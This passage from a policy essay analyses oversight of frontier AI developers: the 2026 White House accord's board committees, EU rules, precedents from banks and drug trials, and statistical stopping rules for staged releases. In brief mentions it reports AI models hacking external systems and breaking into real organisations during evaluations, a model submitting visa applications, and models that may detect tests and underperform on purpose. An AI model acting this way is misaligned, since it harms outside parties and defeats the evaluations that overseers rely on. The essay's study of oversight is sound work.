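On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. He had read it as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry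 did.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the pause came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is a counterexample to the fear that shareholders will always punish a delay. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies, so the company had reasons besides the models' test results to show restraint.

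The trustees may have pressed for the pause in private, or the directors they chose may have made the decision easier for Amodei. It could equally have been his own idea. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He wants new laws that would let the government block risky training. Under Anthropic's present rules, he and the responsible scaling officer normally decide whether to hold back a model.

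## The board committees promised to the White House in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Each company promised that an independent board committee would oversee the safety of its most advanced models. Few AI developers had a board-level risk committee at the end of 2025, so the promise could make such committees much more common.

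*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four chief executives among the signatories: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

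### What the companies agreed to

The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one page of signatures. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

First, each company must monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. This monitoring covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. Fourth, an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the internal and external auditors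 and the people who run the controls, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

This is close to the three lines of defence in a bank, with a board committee above them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

### Whether the committee can stop a release

None of the four layers gives the committee the power to halt a release. Its members could argue that they cannot "ensure" a repair unless they can hold a model back until the repair is finished. But a chief executive could answer that software companies often repair products after launch. The layers set no deadline for repairs and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the committee and the managers.

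Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with a launch planned for 1 June, had signed the accord. Its internal team reports the failed hacking test to the board committee, which tells the managers to fix the problem. The chief executive adds a filter, releases the model on time and promises a better filter in July. The committee has received the report and the managers are working on a fix, so Larkfield could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

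Larkfield's directors could prevent this by giving the committee more power than the accord requires. American company law generally lets a board delegate authority to a committee, and OpenAI's board did so with its safety committee in 2024.

The reporting line could be valuable even without a power to halt launches. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is harder to keep such warnings from directors who hear from the safety staff directly. This depends on staff being able to write to the committee without a manager editing the report first, which the four layers do not address.

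### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company has now committed to do.

| What each company will do | By when |
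|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

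The commitment on board committees is the weakest of the five because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. A single meeting would also be a modest start, since the Federal Reserve requires a large bank's risk committee to meet at least quarterly.

Stan points out that there is a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing their work. The auditors may also start with little to audit against, because the minimum standards are due a month later. Those standards are internal, so a company could set easy ones and pass its audit without being very safe.

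### What the six companies already have

The companies start from very different positions. The share of votes matters because shareholders elect the directors who will sit on the new committees.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Oversight it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half between them | A board committee for risk and compliance, promised in a 2025 lawsuit settlement |
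| Anthropic | The seven founders on general matters | A trust that chooses four of the seven directors |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | A board privacy committee, and the Oversight Board for individual posts |
| Nvidia | Nobody; Huang has less than 4% | The usual board committees, such as audit and pay |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit parent appoints the directors | A safety committee that can halt releases |
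| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with a large majority | Employees responsible for particular risks, under xAI's own safety framework |

OpenAI is the closest to meeting the commitment, but its committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the accord calls for a committee of the company's board. Anthropic needs to form a board committee because its trust is not one. It could fill the committee with directors chosen by the trust, who would not depend on the founders' votes.

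Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other signatories, though it also trains models. Its directors are the least exposed to pressure from a dominant founder, because Huang could not outvote the other shareholders. But Nvidia earns more when its customers train more and larger models, so its committee may have little reason to favour a slower pace.

### Independence from a founder

The accord calls for an "independent" committee, but none of its four layers defines the word. A director can pass all the usual tests of independence and still hold the seat because of one shareholder's support.

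Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta's shares, but most of his carry ten votes each. With 61% of the votes, he can elect every director on his own. If a committee of three independent directors wanted to hold back a model, he could not lawfully order them to change their minds, but they would know he could replace them at the next annual meeting. The same is true of Musk, who both runs SpaceX and controls its votes.

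Google's directors are somewhat better protected. Page and Brin would usually have to vote together to replace one. Pichai, the chief executive, cannot remove a director who blocks one of his launches unless he persuades the founders or many other shareholders.

Meta already has a committee that is better protected than the accord requires. In 2019 the company reached a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, over its handling of users' data, and the terms required an independent privacy committee of the board. Independent directors nominate the committee's members, and removing one takes a supermajority. The committee also approves the officers who run the privacy programme, and only it can dismiss them.

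Meta could extend the same protection to its AI committee. But it accepted the privacy committee to settle a case brought by a regulator that could have taken it to court, and no regulator backs the accord. Even with that protection in place, the FTC accused Meta in 2023 of failing to comply fully with the order. Meta disputed the accusation.

### Who chooses the auditor

The accord relies on outside auditors to tell the committee whether the controls work, but each company will hire its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assurance of AI systems and would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. Her question is still a good one, because an auditor that wants another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Unlike in financial auditing, the profession also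 has no long-established standard for testing whether a model is safe.

A board committee could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the auditor itself, as the audit committees of listed American companies do with their accountants. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for EY, encourages directors to oversee AI more actively. EY is one of the four largest accounting firms and could gain work from the new audits.

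### What Europe asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Its safety chapter applies to models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The EU's AI Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The code makes different people responsible for overseeing the company's safety work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. A company can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. Anthropic's trust might qualify as such a body. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run the business that creates them, and everyone with these duties must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

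Unlike the four layers of the accord, the code has a rule about stopping. A company promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. The code leaves this judgment to the company and does not reserve it for the independent committee. A chief executive who considers a risk acceptable could therefore satisfy this part of the code over the committee's objections, at least until a regulator looked into it.

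Signing the code is voluntary, as signing the accord was, but the code is tied to a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents (CGTN, 2026). Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it is meeting those requirements, and a company that refuses to sign must show this by other means.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $200 billion, the maximum would be $6 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If an internal committee warns of an unacceptable risk in Europe, an outside regulator therefore has the power to act. But these powers are only four months old, and a committee has no automatic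 right to call on them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It has since promised the White House a committee that it would not promise the EU, perhaps because the American commitment is much looser.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reports, and Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have indirect legal effects. A listed company might face a claim that it misled investors if it told them about a safety committee that never met. The committee's papers could also support an oversight claim like the one against Boeing's directors. Both kinds of claim would normally come after the harm had occurred.

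### The case for self-policing

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the White House fears the United States could lose its lead over China.

This approach has advantages, since the companies know their models better than any government does and can change an internal rule in days. If the companies meet the January deadline, the committees will have met about four months after the signing, whereas the EU took more than four years to get from the first proposal of the AI Act to its first duties for general-purpose models. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono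 (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

The administration also followed up on the accord in October, when the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told AI developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

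### The case against it

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it costs them money. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argued before the signing in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that developers need outside regulation to make them decide in the public interest. Many Americans seem to share the worry. In a September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (reported in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

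A June executive order had already invited developers to show their most capable models to security agencies before release, but it gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the order a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to stop dangerous releases.

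The administration has some compulsory powers, and it used them that same month. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. The government can therefore halt a model, but export law is a crude tool for safety because its purpose is to control what foreigners can obtain.

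It might not do so for the sake of a board committee. The accord leaves enforcement mostly to political pressure from an administration that wants AI development to continue quickly. The administration also has close ties to the signatories. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove that OpenAI would be treated more gently, but there would be less reason to suspect favoritism from a regulator with fixed legal duties.

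The companies want more than the accord, but they disagree about what. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that their proposals varied and lacked clear rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an industry standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Amodei, who called the accord only "a start", proposed in November that the government be able to block risky training.

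## What the cases share, and whether the precedents fit AI

Drug companies, banks and technology firms have set up very different overseers. The table compares fourteen of them by who chooses and pays the members, what the members see, what they can order, and which outsiders can act if managers ignore them.

| Body | Who chooses and pays members | What members see | What they can order | Who outside can act | When they disagreed with management |
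|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-trial monitoring boards | The sponsor, under an agreed charter | Results by treatment group, before managers | Nothing | Ethics committees, drug regulators | Sponsors almost always follow the advice |
| Lehman Brothers' directors | Shareholders; Lehman paid | Reports of broken limits | Asset sales, a new chief executive | The SEC, which did not press | They supported the strategy |
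| Credit Suisse's risk committee | Shareholders; the bank paid | One mention of Archegos, in an appendix | Higher margin | Bank supervisors | They never discussed Archegos |
| Silicon Valley Bank's directors | Shareholders; the bank paid | Inadequate reports from managers | Bond sales, protection against rising rates | The Federal Reserve, which acted too slowly | They tolerated repeated breaches |
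| Boeing's directors, 2018–2019 | Shareholders; Boeing paid | The chief executive's account | A halt to deliveries | The FAA | They accepted his account |
| Boeing's ombudsperson | Boeing | Complaints from certification staff | Nothing | The FAA | No public record |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board itself; Meta pays through a trust | Cases, and the answers Meta gives | Removal or return of single posts | Nobody | Meta obeyed rulings but changed its rules without asking |
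| Google's 2019 council | Google | Nothing; it never met | Nothing | Nobody | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Contracts and systems, through their own experts | Nothing | A regulator, on patient data only | DeepMind fixed some faults, then closed the panel |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Products under discussion | Nothing | Nobody | Axon took its advice on face recognition but not on the Taser drone |
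| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | The directors themselves | What managers and some employees told them | Dismissal of the chief executive | State attorneys general | He returned within days and three directors left |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | The safety information the company's directors get | A halt to a release | California's attorney general, in court | Two delays, with no known resistance |
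| Anthropic's trust | The trustees themselves | Briefings and risk reports | Removal of four of the seven directors | Some long-standing stockholders | No known disagreement |
| Committees under the White House accord | Mostly shareholders; the companies pay | Reports from auditors and safety staff | Nothing specified | Nobody; political pressure only | Not yet at work |

At Lehman, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, the directors did not oppose management over the danger that ruined or damaged the company, so we don't know whether management would have obeyed an order from them.

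### Explanations that do not fit every case

A board can be effective without binding power and can fail with it, though critics tend to blame a failure on one missing feature like this. Axon's board had no binding power, so the company could announce its drone plan against the board's vote. But drug-trial boards have none either, and their members report that sponsors almost always follow their advice. Lehman's directors had binding power but did not use it. OpenAI's directors used theirs in 2023, and their decision was reversed in less than a week.

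Late or filtered information explains more of the failures, including those at Credit Suisse and Boeing. Timely information looks necessary in every case, because nobody can stop a danger they have not heard of. Meta's board won changes to the cross-check programme only after a newspaper had revealed its size. But timely information is not enough. Lehman's directors knew that the firm was over its limits, and the Vioxx trial's monitoring board discussed the excess deaths and let the trial go on.

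Board members do not always give in to managers who can remove them. The FDA says drug-trial monitoring boards are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", which generally picks the members, sets their task and pays them. Yet the board in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial ended a billion-dollar project in a day. Most members of such boards have their main job elsewhere, which probably helps them resist pressure. Meta, by contrast, cannot remove the members of its Oversight Board, but it could rewrite the board's rules without consulting them.

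An outside enforcer is no guarantee either. Lehman, Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing all had regulators that knew something of the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss supervisor voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Axon's board had no regulator behind it, but the company still gave up face recognition in 2019. Axon reversed that decision about six years later, so an enforcer may matter most for how long a result lasts.

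A narrow remit does no harm if it includes the dangerous decision. Meta's Oversight Board was kept out of the rule changes of January 2025 because its remit was too narrow. A drug trial's monitoring board covers only one trial, but its remit includes the question of whether that trial should continue. A broad remit does not guarantee safety, since Lehman's directors were responsible for the whole firm and it still collapsed.

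A body can stop a dangerous launch only if it hears about the danger in time, decides to act, has a remit that covers the decision, and issues an order that survives management's response. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, the body would stop 41% of dangerous launches. Giving it orders that managers could never overturn would raise that only to 51%.

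These fourteen cases are enough to refute the claim that one feature always decides the outcome, but not to estimate how much each feature contributes, partly because several are famous only for what went wrong.

### A stopping rule for a staged release

A monitoring board agrees on its thresholds before it sees any results, and an AI company could do the same for a staged release. OpenAI coined the term "staged release" for its language model GPT-2, according to Schuett and colleagues. OpenAI released smaller versions first and planned to release larger ones only if it saw no meaningful misuse. A company can also stage a release by giving one model to a few customers and then to more.

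Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with a launch planned for 1 June, and its committee decide to tolerate one severe incident per million sessions. They define a severe incident as one in which the model's help lets someone break into a computer network. The first stage lasts for two million sessions, so at the tolerated rate Larkfield should expect two incidents. The probability of exactly k incidents is then

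P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

At the tolerated rate, the probability of seven or more incidents is about 0.45%, so seven incidents would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. The committee could agree in advance to suspend the release at the seventh incident, without waiting for the end of the stage. Because the count can only rise, stopping as soon as it reaches seven does not increase the chance of a false alarm.

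The threshold also determines how many dangerous models get through. The table gives the chance that Larkfield would suspend the release at two possible thresholds.

| True rate per million sessions | Suspend at seven incidents | Suspend at five incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerated) | 0.45% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 90% |

With a threshold of seven, a model twice as dangerous as Larkfield tolerates would pass the first stage 89% of the time. Drug-trial boards usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit, and the committee might prefer a threshold of five for the same reason. With that threshold, it would suspend about one in twenty acceptable models.

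The calculation treats incidents as independent. If one attacker posts a trick online and twenty people copy it that afternoon, the count will jump for a single reason. The committee should still suspend the release, but it could not use the count to estimate the long-run rate.

Larkfield also has to decide what counts as a failure before the release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which includes only harmful answers, with broader ones that add first other failures to refuse, then gibberish. The models' relative failure rates changed with the definition. Managers who chose the definition afterwards could probably find one that kept the count below seven.

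Few companies plan this kind of follow-up, even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release. The paper proposes using formal statistical tests to detect any decline in a tool's performance, much as a trial tests for a difference between groups.

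### What a clean record proves

If Larkfield sees no incidents in two million sessions, the true incident rate could still be above the tolerated rate. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce no incidents only 5% of the time. For n sessions this is about 3/n, or 1.5 per million here. Larkfield would need about three million sessions without an incident to bring the limit down to one per million.

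Some incidents will also escape notice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats a period with no recorded incidents as "absence of evidence", because incidents may have gone undetected or unreported. If Larkfield learned of only one in four break-ins, a true rate of four per million would look like the tolerated rate of one per million.

Counting early incidents can't warn of a rare catastrophe, because the first incident counted would be the disaster that the committee was supposed to prevent. If a model causes one catastrophe per billion sessions, the first stage has a 0.2% chance of revealing it. After a full release with 100 million sessions a day, Larkfield should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

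Tests before release have a similar weakness. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. In the example, a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test the size of AdvBench, a public collection of such requests. If a committee initially thought failure rates of one in 100 and one in 200 were equally likely, the clean result should cut the probability it assigns to the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, that probability should fall only to about 44%.

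Tests of this size can provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Even if 100,000 independent requests produce no failures, that result cannot halve the odds that the worse failure rate is the true one if that rate is below about one in 72,000.

Kaur's calculation also suggests that a committee should ask how often attackers break into acceptable models, which the usual "attack success rate" leaves out. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break into 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 routine requests aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. If the team would also break into 90% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would not help the committee tell whether the model was dangerous or acceptable.

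### Where drug trials and AI releases differ

A monitoring board can compare two groups of similar patients, so it can tell a drug's side effects from illness that would have occurred anyway. But when a hacker has used Larkfield's model to break into a network, nobody knows whether an older model or a search engine would have been enough.

Larkfield could create a control group by giving the new model to a random half of its customers and the old one to the rest. Seven incidents with the new model and one with the old, over equal numbers of sessions, would be fairly good evidence of harm. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that unfavourable to the new one would occur about 3.5% of the time. But attackers could open several accounts to get the model they wanted. And unlike the patients in a trial, the hospitals they attacked would not have agreed to take part.

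Drug trials usually have an agreed endpoint, such as death within a year. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found that no major framework for regulating AI puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical system may fail at most once in a billion hours. The paper proposes that a public authority set such a limit for each use of AI, with a statistical test to check whether a system meets it. The test covers a system's own errors but not deliberate attacks, so it would not have caught Larkfield's problem.

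Lawmakers have started to define the worst outcomes. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A committee could use this definition to identify what it must prevent, but would still have no early warning signs to count.

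The damage can also begin before a release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then checked about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. A committee whose powers began at release would have had no authority over any of these tests. A drug trial's sponsor can stop handing out pills, but a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work.

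Unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which would hide a dangerous skill. Stopping a drug trial makes its participants safer whatever other companies do, but if Larkfield holds back a model, attackers may use a rival's instead.

The procedures of drug trials carry over to AI better than the statistics do. An AI company can write its rules before it has results, let someone outside the product team analyse the results, and send them to the oversight committee without a manager's edits. Drug trials also keep the sponsor from seeing results by treatment group. That would be harder to copy because an AI company's engineers need test results to fix the model, but an outside laboratory could run a final set of tests and give the committee the results before the company sees them.

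### How to design the body

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of such a body into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Its responsibilities could include advising the directors, overseeing releases and research publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. They consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points at which to intervene. After the events of summer 2026, the body's responsibilities should also cover training and internal testing.

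The body can be part of the company or a separate organisation under contract to it. A separate body is more independent and could build expertise by serving several companies, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one because they would lose control. An internal body gets information more easily, but managers or directors can disband it.

Most of the boards examined have between 10 and 20 members. A smaller board decides faster, but one member's conflict of interest affects it more. Members also need enough time for the work. Axon's old board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. That schedule might be enough for face recognition, which a company can debate for years, but not for a laboratory that releases a new model every few weeks.

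Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority or quorum (the number of members who must attend) can bias a body toward inaction. For example, if Larkfield's committee could delay a launch only by a unanimous vote of all three members, one absence would let the launch go ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends avoiding this by letting any worried member of staff trigger a first halt, with longer pauses needing approval from increasingly senior people. To resume training, the technical team would have to convince the board that the risks were tolerable. The proposal is for a single national project with a board that Congress empowers by law, so it does not have to deal with competing American companies.

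Schuett and colleagues advise a board to combine several sources of information. Managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic, while internal auditors and outside assessors are probably the most objective. Schuett and colleagues also think a board's value depends mostly on whether its members are able and willing to pursue its purpose, which fits what happened at Lehman.

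Rosenbacke and colleagues first propose measures a laboratory could take alone. It would record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would also publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and which checks the laboratory must finish before taking the next step. A growing backlog of unfinished checks would be a warning even before an accident. Three of the four say they are working on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could profit from the idea.

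In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board goes further, calling for binding powers, members the company does not choose, and a mandate to act before harm occurs. The essay also suggests that Meta's board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors. This would cost little and give the directors an account that managers had not written.

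Other proposals put the check outside the company. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that a board of independent technical experts review models, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. In June, Dario Amodei had asked for mandatory outside audits and a government power to block dangerous models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) compares that power to grounding unsafe aircraft. A company's own committee could still help under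 either plan, because it can review a model months before the thirty days begin.

### Objections to a power to halt

If a committee can halt a launch, managers may treat its silence as approval and blame it after an accident. A record that shows what the committee saw and names those who chose to go ahead makes that harder. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge people on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, rather than on how the decision turned out. This standard seems right, though it may be hard to maintain after a disaster.

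Drug trials give little reason to fear constant delay. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* covers 586 published trials in which someone had analysed early results, with or without a monitoring board. Of these, 444 continued as planned and 22, or about 4%, stopped early for harm. An AI committee might intervene more often, because its members would have less experience and no agreed endpoint.

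Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. Suppose a six-week delay costs $30 million and an attack through Larkfield's model would do $2 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1.5 percentage points. But if Larkfield would have to pay only $200 million of the damage, its managers have a financial reason to wait only if the chance falls by more than 15 points. When the reduction is between 1.5 and 15 points, an independent committee and a profit-seeking manager should disagree even if they believe the same test results.

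Competition weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. If attackers could do half the damage with a rival's model, the delay has to lower the risk from Larkfield's model by 3 points instead of 1.5. During a long halt, Larkfield might also lose its place in the market to a less careful company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up, as some treaties do, but a thirty-day delay by one company doesn't need such an agreement.

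Capture is harder to prevent, because the people who understand frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a waiting period before an overseer can work for the laboratory. They also point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Having to report to an outside body can make up for some lost independence. In a Dutch trial of gout drugs, described in *Urate-lowering therapy following a treat-to-target continuation strategy*, both of the monitoring board's "independent" members work at the clinic that sponsors the trial. But if the sponsor does not fully follow the board's advice, it must send that advice to the ethics committee and explain why. An AI company could accept the same duty towards a regulator without giving its committee any new power.

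The hardest objection to answer is that a committee may give false reassurance. Customers, regulators and the company's other teams may become less careful if they count on it. Formal descriptions of a committee can add to the false reassurance. At the end of 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90% for its board-level risk oversight and Anthropic 75% for having an additional body outside its board, based on what the companies had written down. The public did not learn that OpenAI's committee had ever delayed a model until the committee's chair testified in court in May 2026.

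Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how many decisions its overseers challenged, how many changed as a result and how many they stopped. They want a company whose overseers have never stopped anything to say so plainly instead of describing its procedures. A low number could mean that the models were safe or that the overseers were timid. A company can remove some of the doubt with a drill, in which the committee orders a halt on an ordinary working day and an outside observer times how long the engineers take to comply.
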